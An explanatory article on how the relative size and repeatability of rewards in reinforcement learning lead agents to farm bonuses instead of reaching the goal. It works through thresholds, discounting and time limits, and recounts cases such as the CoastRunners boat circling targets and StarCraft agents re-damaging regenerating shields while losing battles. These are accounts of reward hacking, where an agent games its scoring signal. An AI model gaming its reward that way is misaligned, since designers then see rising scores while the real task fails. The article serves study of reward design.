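# How the relative size of rewards shapes what a reinforcement learning agent does, and why large or repeatable bonuses lead it to collect points instead of reaching the goal

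## What does a learning agent maximise, and why do designers add bonuses?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, rather than by being shown the right move. The designer writes a rule that awards points for certain events, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that it collects more points. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) lists video games, car driving and the steering of stratospheric balloons among the uses of reinforcement learning.

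Very often the rule rewards more than one kind of event. A battle game might give a small reward for each enemy killed and a larger one for winning, because its designers believe that kills usually help to win. The algorithm tries to maximise only the total of these rewards. If the reward for each kill is large enough, or if enemies never run out, a program may get the highest total by continuing to kill enemies and never winning.

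### States, actions and returns

In such a battle game on a small map, the learning program, called the *agent*, controls one army. At every step the agent receives the *state*, a description of where the units are and how much health each has left. It then picks an *action*, such as moving a unit north or firing at a neighbour. The game moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, which is a single number and usually zero. An *episode* is one complete game, from the opening position to victory, defeat or the time limit. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training consists of changing this rule. The rule may involve chance, such as firing with probability 0.8 and retreating with probability 0.2.

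Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for a kill and 10 for a win. The reward for winning is a *terminal reward* because it comes at the end of the episode. A reward that comes earlier, like the one for a kill, is a *bonus*, or intermediate reward.

The agent maximises its *return*, the total reward it collects in an episode, with later rewards usually counted for less. The *discount factor*, written γ, sets how much less. It is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward shrinks by that factor for each step it lies in the future. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from the first step as

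G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

In a five-step game with a kill on the second step, another on the fourth and victory on the fifth, the rewards are 0, 1, 0, 1, 10. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.9 × 1 + 0.729 × 1 + 0.6561 × 10, or about 8.19, compared with a plain sum of 12. If the win came on the twentieth step instead, its 10 points would count for only 1.35, little more than one immediate kill. Designers therefore tend to set γ closer to 1. With γ = 0.99, the same late win counts for 8.26. Murphy offers one interpretation of γ, in which the agent behaves as if the game had a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at the next step.

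Most games involve chance, so the same policy earns different returns from game to game. Training raises the *expected* return, which is the average over many games, and a policy with the highest possible average is *optimal*. Winning counts toward this average only through the 10 points it earns. The *true objective* is what the designer cares about, here the share of games won, and the designer has to measure it separately.

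A widely used family of algorithms estimates the return to expect from a state and compares it with the return that follows an action. The amount by which the actual return exceeds the estimate is the action's *advantage*. The algorithm makes the action more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

### Why a reward for winning alone teaches so slowly

The reward that best matches the goal of the battle game would be given only for winning. Researchers call this a *sparse reward*, because most early attempts receive no reward.

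An untrained policy acts more or less at random. If winning takes ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, a random player wins about once in a million games. Until the first win, every game returns zero and the algorithm learns to predict zero, so every advantage is zero and the algorithm has no basis for favouring one action over another.

Sparse rewards can be even harder to find in real games. In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained agents on μRTS, a simplified strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings, produce units and fight. By their formula, a 10×10 map allows about 92 million distinct commands at each step, including invalid ones, and the agent builds each command from smaller choices. In one task, the only reward was 1 point per combat unit produced. To earn it, an agent had to harvest resources, build a barracks, produce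 the unit and then move it out of the way of the next. Agents trained with this sparse reward produced an average of 0.00 combat units over ten training runs.

After a first lucky win, the learning algorithm still has to work out which of several hundred actions contributed to it. Marvin Minsky described this difficulty, known as *credit assignment*, in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish it from exploration with the example of a key that opens a door with a reward behind it. Exploration is complete once the agent has stumbled through the whole sequence. The algorithm then has to learn from that experience that picking up the key mattered. Their survey cites several studies in which standard algorithms failed to get a reliable signal from a few isolated successes, and it treats the minimum success rate an algorithm needs as an open question.

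Many methods fall back on recency and give most credit to whatever happened just before the reward. In the battle game, they would give the last shot most of the credit even if capturing a bridge two hundred steps earlier had decided the outcome. This is a problem of *delay*, which Pignatelli and colleagues stress is different from sparsity. When rewards are delayed, the agent's actions may affect the outcome all the time, but the effect appears late. Rewards are sparse when the outcome stays the same whatever the agent does, except in a few rare cases. An untrained agent that is rewarded only for winning usually faces both problems.

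### Paying for progress

Designers usually deal with a sparse reward by adding bonuses for steps that seem to lead towards the goal, so that the agent learns faster. This is called *reward shaping*. In the μRTS task, Huang and Ontañón added 1 point for harvesting a resource, 1 for bringing it home and 1 for each building, and raised the reward for a combat unit to 7. Agents trained on this reward averaged 9.57 combat units, compared with 0.00 under the sparse reward, so it is easy to see why designers use bonuses.

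The agents did less well at beating a weak, semi-random opponent. The sparse version gave +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and agents trained on it averaged −0.07. The shaped version gave 5 for winning, 7 for each combat unit, 1 for each valid attack, and 1 or less for harvesting, building and approaching the enemy. Measured by match results, its agents averaged 0.08, barely better than a draw. A typical agent built workers, barracks and soldiers and attacked enemy units, but had still not won after 6,000 ticks of the game clock.

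The reward for one soldier was larger than the reward for winning. That may well explain why the agent was slow, but the experiment never varied the reward weights, so it can't prove this. The full game was also the hardest of the tasks, which could be another reason. These results are from 2020, and game-playing agents have become much stronger since, so the scores don't show what agents can do today. The trade-off that Huang and Ontañón describe doesn't depend on the scores. With too little shaping, the agent never finds the goal, and with too much, it learns to maximise the bonuses. Their example is a chess program that earns a point for every captured piece and learns to take pieces while losing the game. Murphy's example is a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it, step away and touch it again. In general, adding bonuses can change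 which policy is best, unless they take a special form called potential-based shaping.

### How several aims become one number

A bonus scheme turns several aims into a single reward, nearly always by a *weighted sum*, also called linear scalarisation. The designer multiplies each kind of reward by a number, its *reward weight*, and adds the results. *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) writes this as a list of rewards times a list of weights, with the weights between 0 and 1 and summing to 1. In the battle game the weights are 1 and 10. Since returns are themselves sums, the expected return of a policy π splits up in the same way:

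J(π) = w_kill · K(π) + w_win · W(π)

K(π) is the expected number of kills under that policy and W(π) the expected number of wins per game, both discounted. The algorithm optimises only J. According to *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (2024), a weighted sum of objectives is always equivalent to an ordinary problem with one reward function, so listing the objectives separately gains a designer nothing in theory but makes the reward easier to specify in practice.

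Designers set the weights mostly by trial and error. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a power plant. Engineers give the agent a large penalty for a flood, a reward for electricity, and a small penalty for every step in which farmers go short of water. They train the agent, watch what it does, then change the numbers and train again until the behaviour looks acceptable. Because they try only some of the possible weightings, the one they stop at may be far from the best.

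An operator who wants twice the electricity can't count on getting it by doubling the reward for electricity, because weights and outcomes may not be proportional, as Hayes and colleagues warn. In the formula above, changing w_kill doesn't change K or W for any given policy. It can only change which policy scores highest. So a designer may raise a weight several times and see no difference, then raise it a little more and get an agent that plays very differently.

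The field's working assumption, called the reward hypothesis, is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Some researchers doubt this. Murphy says its truth depends on what one means by goals, and Hayes and colleagues deny that additive rewards can express all human preferences, citing fairness between several people as one difficult case. For kills and wins, the assumption causes little trouble, and the difficulty is choosing how much weight to give each.

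### Only the ratio matters to the best policy

We can compare two policies for the battle game, ignoring discounting. "Rush" kills two enemies on the way to a win, while "Hunt" kills eight and never wins.

| Points for a kill / a win | Return of Rush | Return of Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 10 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 / 70 | 84 | 56 |
| 3 / 10 | 16 | 24 |

Multiplying both rewards by seven changes every return and leaves the order alone. Tripling the kill reward by itself reverses the order.

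If every reward is multiplied by the same positive factor c, every policy's expected return is also multiplied by c, so the policy with the highest return stays the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call this positive linear scaling in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the changes that preserve the whole set of optimal policies. A designer can therefore divide both weights by w_kill without changing which policies are optimal, so only the ratio w_win / w_kill matters. Whether 10 points is a lot for a win depends on what else earns points.

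This result covers multiplying rewards. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) gives the short proof and extends the claim to adding a constant to every reward, but only for episodes of fixed length. In the battle game, the agent can influence when the episode ends. If every step earns 1 extra point, an agent that makes the game last a hundred steps collects an extra 100 points, ten times the value of winning.

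The other caution is that the result describes the best policy, which a learning agent may not reach. Some agents explore by choosing actions at random, with odds that depend on the estimated rewards. In an example of Murphy's, an agent with estimates of 6 and 4 for two actions picks the better one 88% of the time. If both estimates are divided by ten and everything else stays the same, that falls to 55%, so the agent tries the worse action much more often even though the best policy hasn't changed.

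### What counts as farming

*Farming* means collecting bonuses repeatedly without advancing the true objective. If the enemy in the battle game had a camp that sent out a new soldier every few steps, an agent could wait beside it and shoot each arrival, increasing its return until the game ended while its win rate fell to zero. In the best-known case, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a boat circled a lagoon hitting targets that kept reappearing and did not finish its race.

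In such a case the software works correctly. The soldiers die, the rule gives a point for each kill, and the agent collects those points. An agent that exploits a bug instead benefits from an error in the code, which might credit the same kill twice or count a kill that never happened. An agent that tampers with the reward signal interferes with the mechanism that computes or stores the reward, for instance by overwriting the score in memory. Writers often call all of these reward hacking, but they need different repairs. A programmer can fix the double count, and better security can protect the score. Neither repair prevents farming, so the designer has to change which events earn reward, or how much they earn. The line between farming and exploiting a bug is not always sharp. If dead soldiers return because someone forgot to delete them, one could fairly call the result a bug, and the learning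 algorithm would respond to the points in the same way.

Farming needs a *repeatable event*, one that can earn its bonus any number of times in an episode. A bonus for crossing a river for the first time can be earned only once. Other events can repeat until something runs out, as harvesting did in μRTS. In the task of producing combat units, Huang and Ontañón saw agents with the shaped reward harvest every resource on the map before making any soldiers, probably because the harvesting points were so easy to get. If the resources had grown back, nothing would have forced the agents to switch to making soldiers.

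## When does collecting bonuses pay better than reaching the goal?

Suppose the enemy camp in the battle game sends out a new soldier every ten steps, and the enemy headquarters is fifty steps away. The agent can wait at the camp and shoot each soldier for 1 point, or it can march to the headquarters and win, which earns 10 points and ends the game. There is no time limit. The agent stays at the camp even though a win is worth ten times as much as a kill, and a short calculation shows why.

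### The threshold

Call the bonus b and the number of steps between bonuses k. The first bonus arrives on step k and counts for bγ^(k−1). The second arrives k steps later and counts for γ^k times as much as the first, and so on without end. The whole series adds up to

L = bγ^(k−1) / (1 − γ^k)

If the goal pays W and lies d steps away, going straight there earns

G = γ^(d−1)W

Going to the goal is better only if G is larger than L, which means that

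W/b > γ^(k−d) / (1 − γ^k)

In the example, k is 10 and d is 50. The table gives the result for several discount factors.

| γ | Kills for ever, at 1 point each | One win, at 10 points | W/b needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 104 |
| 0.978 | 4.10 | 3.36 | 12.2 |
| 0.99 | 9.55 | 6.11 | 15.6 |
| 0.999 | 99.6 | 9.52 | 105 |

Designers raise γ so that a late win keeps its value. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the value of the win from 6.11 to 9.52, but it also increases the value of the kills from 9.55 to 99.6. A far-sighted agent counts hundreds of later kills that a short-sighted agent would ignore, while it can collect the win only once. As γ approaches 1, the threshold grows without limit, roughly as 1/(k(1 − γ)).

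Making the agent short-sighted doesn't help much either. At γ = 0.9, the headquarters is so far away that discounting reduces the value of a win to almost nothing. The threshold is lowest when γ^k = 1 − k/d, which here means γ ≈ 0.978. Even then, a win must be worth 12.2 kills, so a win of 10 points is too small at any discount factor.

Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, prove that even in a task with no bonuses, discounting can make an agent circle for ever and miss a goal it could reach. In their example, a robot stands at position 0 on a line, with the goal at position 5. A step from position x costs x + 1, so the walk costs 15 in total. The robot can also push against the end of the line for ever, at a cost of 1 per step. Without discounting, the cost of pushing grows without limit, so walking is better.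 With γ = 0.9, pushing for ever costs 10 and the walk about 11.4, so the best policy is to keep pushing. Raising γ to 0.95 makes walking the best policy for this robot, but raising γ can make the agent at the camp do worse.

The frequency of the bonus matters about as much as its size. If the camp sends out a soldier every five steps instead of ten, the threshold at γ = 0.99 rises from 15.6 to about 32. The threshold also rises with distance, reaching about 71 if the headquarters is 200 steps away and soldiers still appear every ten steps. If the final attack succeeds only half the time and failure ends the game with nothing, W has to double.

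*Reasoning without Regret* (Chitra, 2025), a paper on training language models to reason, gives a bound for a loop that gives a reward on every step. The reward r per step must be less than (1 − γ) times the value of the target, minus any safety margin, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, that is less than a hundredth of the target's value. The bound doesn't account for the steps needed to reach the target, so a distant target requires an even smaller reward.

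All this depends on the goal ending the game. *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (2021) treats the opposite case, in which the agent can stay at the goal and collect the largest reward there on every step. It proves that in this case, a γ close enough to 1 always makes going to the goal better than staying at a place that gives less reward per step. The agent can collect reward forever at either place, so if it values future rewards almost as much as immediate ones, it does better at the place with the higher rate.

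### Why the agent leaves at once or never

It might seem sensible to shoot a few soldiers first and then go and win. Suppose the agent completes n rounds at the camp before it marches. It collects the first n terms of the endless series, and the win comes nk steps later than it would have. Its return is

(1 − γ^(nk)) · L + γ^(nk) · G

This is a weighted average of what the two pure plans earn, because the weights are positive and add up to 1, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. With γ = 0.99 and a 10-point win, marching at once earns 6.11 and never marching earns 9.55. Marching after three rounds earns 7.01, and marching after ten earns 8.29.

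After each kill, the agent is in the same position as before, with the same choice and unlimited time ahead. If one more round was worth it the first time, it's worth it every time. At exactly the threshold, all these plans are equally good. The argument fails if the camp runs out of soldiers, if the game has a deadline, or if the agent gains something in the loop that makes the march easier.

### A known time limit

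Suppose the game stops after 1,000 steps, the agent can observe how many steps remain, and γ is 1. Collecting bonuses until the end earns 100 points, and going straight to the goal earns 10. The best plan is to collect bonuses for 950 steps, then spend the last 50 going to the goal and reach it on the final step, for a return of 95 + 10 = 105.

The agent forgoes about d/k bonuses during the march, so marching raises its total score if W exceeds about bd/k, which is 5 points here. This threshold doesn't depend on the length of the game. An agent trained to this optimum wins every game, so a designer would have to look at when it wins, not just its win rate, to notice the farming. Raising W doesn't make the agent leave earlier. Even if the win were worth a million points, the agent would score more by collecting its 95 kills first, unless waiting made the win less certain.

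The same ratio appears if the game restarts after every win and the agent maximises its average reward per step. Farming then earns b/k per step and winning earns W/d. Georgiev and colleagues analyse restarts for a robot that minimises its average cost, and find that the reward for reaching the goal has to lie within a range. If the reward is too small, the robot repeats a low-cost loop instead of going to the goal. If it is too large, the robot may take a route with fewer steps but a higher total cost, because it then collects the reward more often.

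A deadline only has this effect if the agent can tell how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a two-state game. In the first state, the agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump to the second state for 1 point. It can't leave the second state, and it loses a point on every further step there. An agent that knows the remaining time can learn to wait until the final step and then jump. Without that information, its best option is never to jump. Similarly, if an agent at the camp has no clock and always makes the same choice in the same situation, it can only leave at once or stay to the end. The win must then be worth more than 100 kills, rather than more than five, for leaving to earn more.

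Pardo and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward. When its input included the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain distance, which they call a "photo finish". These experiments are small and date from 2017, but a stronger learner would still do this, because it would more reliably find the timing that gives the most reward.

Many training programs stop a game after a fixed number of steps just so they can start a new one from a fresh position. Pardo and colleagues recommend that these programs add the estimated value of the last position to the return, a technique called *bootstrapping*, so that the agent learns to act as if the game had continued. The agent at the camp then learns to act as if the game were endless, so with γ = 0.99 the win must again be worth 15.6 kills, even though every training game stops at step 1,000.

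### A constant reward for every step

In the hopping task, one agent without a clock and with γ = 1 learned to stay in place and collect a bonus for staying alive. Such a bonus adds a constant to the reward at every step, so it affects the best policy only when the agent can influence how long the episode lasts. When it can, the bonus works like another loop, in which the agent collects reward on every step wherever it is.

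Let c be the constant added to the reward at each step. An agent that reaches the goal on step d stops collecting c, and by the loop formula this loses it γ^d·c/(1 − γ). To make up for the loss, the reward for winning has to grow by γc/(1 − γ), which is 99c at γ = 0.99. So a survival bonus of only 0.1 per step raises the win reward required in the battle game from 15.6 to 25.5 points. A penalty of 0.1 per step lowers it to 5.7, so the 10-point win is enough.

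*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes the extreme case of a task whose only purpose is to reach a goal. If a designer shifts the reward per step to any positive number, such as +1, every optimal policy avoids the goal.

A penalty on each step can also make the agent fail on purpose, if failing ends the episode. Suppose the agent can get itself killed in one step and a defeat earns no points. If the penalty is more than about 0.16 points per step, the penalties over the fifty-step march outweigh the reward for winning, and the best policy is to die immediately. If it is less than about 0.06, the agent goes back to farming. Only a penalty between these values makes it march and win, and the range would shift if the headquarters moved or the camp sent out soldiers faster.

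Both failures have occurred in imitation learning, where a second network rewards the agent for each step that resembles an expert's. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found that, in every environment, agents with only positive rewards failed to learn the task and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked better when completing the task was the only way to end the episode. When there were other ways, episodes ended sooner and the agents succeeded less often. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a similar result for idealised agents, with death modelled as a state of zero reward. Such agents seek death if their rewards are negative and avoid it if they are positive.

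### How small a bonus can trap an agent

In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) describe a small grid where reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, each visit to one square gives a bonus of 100, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. By pushing against a wall, the agent can stay on that square and collect the bonus at every step. The discounted total of these bonuses is 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000, so the agent stays there instead of going to the goal.

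Zhai and colleagues conclude that a bonus significantly larger than the terminal reward will trap the agent if it can be earned repeatedly. A much smaller repeatable bonus can also trap it. At this discount factor, a bonus of b on every step is worth 10b, and the goal is worth at most 10, so any bonus above 1 keeps the agent on the square, even when the goal reward is nearly ten times as large as a single bonus.

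They advise keeping repeatable bonuses small relative to the reward for the goal. They support this with the rewards used to train an agent for the team battle game *Dota 2*, which gave 5 points for a win, 2.25 or more for destroying a tower and 0.006 for gold gained. But it is hard to judge by eye whether a bonus is small enough. If a bonus of 0.006 arrived on every step, its discounted total would be 0.6 points at γ = 0.99 but 6 points at γ = 0.999, more than the reward for a win.

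### Bonuses that the agent can earn only once

A designer can remove the incentive to repeat a loop by making the rewards around every loop add up to zero. For rewards that depend on progress before and after a step, *ViStep-RL* (2026) proves that they add up to zero only if each reward is the difference between scores given to the two states. Giving each bonus only once per episode is often simpler, and most of the analysis by Zhai and colleagues concerns such bonuses.

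The analysis assumes a deterministic world, where an action always has the same result, and no negative rewards. Every bonus has the same size, and the agent can reach the goal from any state. Learning is measured in sweeps of *value iteration*, an algorithm that updates every state's estimated return from the estimates of its neighbours. With a reward only at the goal, each sweep extends the useful estimates one step further from the goal. An agent that starts eight steps away therefore needs eight sweeps before it can find its way, and it then takes the shortest path.

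Suppose next that every route passes the same checkpoints in the same order. The number of sweeps falls to the longest gap between one checkpoint and the next, which is three in the paper's example, and the agent still takes the shortest path. The theorem sets no limit on the size of the bonuses. A checkpoint's bonus could be a thousand times the goal's reward without doing any harm, because every route to the goal collects the same bonuses and each can be collected only once.

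When different routes have different bonuses, another theorem gives conditions under which the agent heads for the nearest bonus until the goal comes within direct reach. Let h be the smallest number of steps between two bonuses, or between a bonus and the goal. The win must be worth less than 1/(1 − γ^h) bonuses, and γ + γ^h must not exceed 1. These conditions are very narrow. At γ = 0.9, the bonuses have to be at least 22 steps apart, and the win can be worth no more than about 1.1 bonuses. At γ = 0.99, the spacing has to be at least 459 steps. The theorem also gives a range of reward sizes for cases where γ + γ^h exceeds 1, but no rewards satisfy it because the lower end of the range is above the upper end.

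The theorem puts an upper limit on the win because it guarantees a visit to the nearest bonus, and a very large win can lead the agent to skip that bonus and take a quicker route. Zhai and colleagues point out that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and their experiments confirm that agents can succeed under much broader ones.

Even when the agent can reach the goal directly, it may detour for a bonus. Going straight to the goal earns γ^(d−1)W. If the nearest bonus is d′ steps away and the goal is at least h steps beyond it, a detour that collects only one bonus earns at most γ^(d′−1)(b + γ^h·W). Zhai and colleagues use such comparisons to work out how near the goal must be for the agent to take the shortest path. With γ = 0.9, h = 10, a bonus of 2 and a win of 10, their condition guarantees the direct route if the goal is no more than five steps further away than the bonus.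 With a win of 1,000, the limit rises to eight steps.

One experiment tested the trade-off in a grid with three routes to the goal, each blocked by locked doors. The agent earned 2 points for every key it picked up and every door it opened, and the discount factor γ was 0.9. The shortest route took 12 steps and had the fewest doors. After 3,150 training episodes, agents that earned 10 points for reaching the goal took 24 steps on average and collected 12 points in bonuses. Agents that earned 1,000 points for reaching it took 12.2 steps and collected about 4.5 points in bonuses. Both groups reached the goal in all 100 trials, so the bonuses lengthened the path but didn't keep the agent from the goal.

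Discounting explains the difference. A 10-point goal is worth 3.14 after 12 steps and 0.89 after 24, so arriving later loses 2.25, which the additional bonuses can outweigh if they come early enough. For a 1,000-point goal the loss is about 225, far more than all the keys and doors could add.

Agents with bonuses took longer paths but learned faster. In a maze with a single route, they reached the goal in all 100 trials after 36 training episodes, compared with 10 of 100 for agents rewarded only at the goal.

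The assumption that the goal always stays within reach is important here. In the battle game, the agent might earn a one-time bonus for capturing a village but lose the army it needs to win. If the bonus is large enough, the best policy is to capture the village and give up the win, even though the bonus can't be repeated. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise notes that one-time milestone bonuses don't accumulate but can still change which course of action the agent prefers.

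### When any imperfect reward can mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study *proxy* rewards in general, meaning rewards that stand in for a true one. They call a proxy *hackable* if one policy can have a higher proxy return than another but a lower true return. With an unhackable proxy, increasing the proxy return never lowers the true return.

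Their first example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that gives 1 point for each clean room is unhackable, because it never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of rooms. If the owner values the kitchen at 3 instead, the same proxy becomes hackable. It scores the attic and bedroom together higher than the kitchen alone, while the owner values them at only 2.5 and so prefers the kitchen.

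Such safe simplifications no longer exist once the robot may choose its actions at random with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

We can see why by plotting each policy in the battle game as a point, with expected kills on the horizontal axis and expected wins on the vertical axis. Policies with equal win rates lie on a horizontal line, while policies with equal training returns lie on a sloping line, because the return is a weighted sum of kills and wins. From any point, moving right and slightly down, at a shallower angle than the sloping line, raises the return but lowers the win rate. An agent can change its action probabilities by tiny amounts, so as long as kills and wins can vary separately,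 some nearby policy lies in that direction. Making a win worth a million kills flattens the sloping line but doesn't make it horizontal, so the direction still exists.

The theorem therefore applies to well-chosen and bad rewards alike. Even when a reward is far above the loop threshold, so that the best policy wins, it is still hackable. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. The theorem matters more for the policies an agent passes through while it learns, because it shows that an increase in return isn't guaranteed to bring an increase in wins. This is true even among policies whose return is close to the best.

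When the set of policies is finite, any true reward has some unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without treating them all as equal. The set of all policies without randomness is finite in the settings studied. Whether a given kill bonus is unhackable depends on its size. Suppose the agent could choose only between Rush, which kills two enemies and wins, and Hunt, which kills eight and never wins. Rewards of 1 for a kill and 10 for a win would be unhackable, but rewards of 3 and 10 would not.

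*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of hacking that comes closer to the loop threshold. The proxy and the true reward must be correlated under a base policy, and optimising the proxy counts as hacking only if it leaves the agent with less true reward than the base policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues. Suppose the base policy in the battle game wins a fifth of its games, and its kills and wins are correlated. Below the threshold, the best policy for the training reward is hacking, because it stays at the camp and never wins. An agent that farms for 950 steps and wins on the last one is not hacking under this definition, because it wins more often than the base policy.

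## In which games and simulations have agents farmed points?

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play the racing game CoastRunners, using the game's own score as the reward and assuming that a boat with a high score would also finish the race well. The game doesn't directly reward players for getting round the course. Instead, they score by hitting targets along the route, and three of these targets, in an isolated lagoon, reappear after being knocked over. The agent learned to drive in a wide circle and hit all three just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

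According to OpenAI, a boat can't score that much by completing the course normally. OpenAI suggested three remedies: letting agents imitate human players, having people rate some of the agent's games, and inferring from many similar games that the goal of a race is to finish. It didn't report testing these ideas on the boat, but it thought a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough.

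The layout of the track mattered as much as the scoring rule. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, that the boat would probably not have gone in circles if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had lacked a lagoon.

### A bicycle and a football

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. The agent earned a bonus for moving towards the goal. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), it learned to ride in small circles, earning unlimited reward without ever reaching the goal.

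Circling earns points if the bicycle is rewarded for riding towards the goal and not penalised for riding away. On a circle with a radius of 10 metres, it gets about 20 metres closer during one half of each lap and loses the same distance during the other half. Fifty laps then earn as much as riding all the way to the goal, and the bicycle can keep circling. Without discounting, enough laps would earn more than any fixed reward for arriving. If the bicycle had lost as many points for each metre away from the goal as it earned for each metre towards it, every lap would have added up to zero.

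The circling was evidently a stage in the work, because Randløv and Alstrøm report that their agent learned to balance and reach the goal. About twenty years later, stronger algorithms learned both skills without reward shaping.

The football agent that kept touching the ball also dates from the 1990s. Murphy describes it as a hypothetical, but *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* reports that it happened and traces it to a 1999 paper. A robot earned a bonus every time it touched the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it repeatedly. It didn't need to play football, since a touch earned the same bonus whether or not it led to a goal.

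In a later experiment, described in *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016), a striker in simulated robot football could earn small rewards for dribbling from a distance and for moving to the ball, and a further reward for scoring. It lost some reward at every step because its team was behind. A standard agent, trained to maximise its expected return, dribbled for a while and then stood on the ball, where it kept receiving the small reward for moving there. It averaged 1.7 goals, compared with 74 for an agent trained by a method that required its average reward to pass a set threshold.

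The standard agent's average reward was −0.3, well below the threshold that the other agent passed. Scoring would have earned more training reward than standing on the ball, but the standard agent had settled on rewards that were easier to find. The loop threshold worked out earlier describes the best policy, so an agent that gets stuck on a worse one can farm points even when reaching the goal would earn more.

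Some designers of the period kept their bonuses tiny from the start. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) bred a team for the 1998 RoboCup simulation league by genetic programming, which keeps the programs with the best scores and recombines their code. This isn't reinforcement learning, but it has the same difficulty, because a random team almost never scores a goal. The score used to select programs had six parts, from getting near the ball to winning the match, and each part counted for more than all the lesser parts together.

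In a longer version of the paper, Andre and Teller explain that a player got full credit for a kick only if the ball rolled out of kicking range, so vibrating beside it would have earned little. All of a player's kicks together were worth at most a hundredth of a goal. Once a team could score goals, the smaller rewards had no appreciable effect on its total. At the tournament, the team won one match, drew one and lost one.

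### Shields that grow back

Experiments on the war game StarCraft II, unlike the accounts above, track both the return and the true objective during training. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) published a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. The aim is to win as many battles as possible, and a battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat. The default reward also gives points for damage and kills. Samvelyan and colleagues encouraged researchers to use this default in every battle to make results comparable, so any flaw in it would affect many experiments.

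*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula as 1 point for each point of health an enemy loses, 10 for a kill and 200 for winning. Protoss units also have shields, which absorb damage before the units lose health. Damaging a shield earns points too, and the shield regenerates if it isn't hit for a while.

One of the battles sets three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which fight up close. Each Zealot has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, according to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022). We can use these figures to work out how much reward the Stalkers can earn.

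| Event | Points | Total against five Zealots |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to health | 1 per point | 500 |
| Damage to shields | 1 per point | 250, and more each time the shields grow back |
| Killing a Zealot | 10 | 50 |
| Winning the battle | 200 | 200 |

A victory in which no shields regenerate earns 1,000 points. Every four full shields that the Stalkers drain again add as much as the bonus for winning. *SMAClite* (2023), a lightweight version of the challenge, sets a nominal maximum of 20 but warns that a team's total can exceed it because health and shields regenerate.

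Mikayel Samvelyan wrote in an account for Dharna and colleagues that agents given this reward passed up chances to kill Protoss units. Instead, they let a unit's shield recover, damaged it again and repeated the cycle. Samvelyan says this maximised their reward but was "obviously not ideal" as a way to play.

Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, recorded how such a policy develops during training. They tested an algorithm called MA-Trace on all fourteen battles of the challenge. In one training run on the battle between Stalkers and Zealots, the team soon won almost every game. Then its average return began to rise quickly while its win rate fell and became unstable. The final median win rate over ten runs of this battle was 0 percent, compared with 78 to 100 percent in the other thirteen.

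The Stalkers had already learned to win, but further training replaced that policy with one that earned more points and lost. A designer who watched only the return would have seen steady improvement. The football striker may have farmed points because it never learned to score, but that can't explain why the Stalkers did.

Winning and farming start with the same manoeuvre in this battle. Stalkers lose to Zealots at close quarters, so they have to shoot, run away and shoot again, and each retreat gives the Zealots' shields time to grow back. Samvelyan and colleagues say that a team must keep this up for at least 100 steps. Zawalski and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a 200-point win on the hundredth step worth about 74 points at the start, about the same as draining one and a half shields straight away.

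The battle has a time limit, but Samvelyan and colleagues don't list a clock among the things a unit observes, and the main version of MA-Trace had no memory for counting steps. Its agents therefore had no direct way to tell when to stop farming and win.

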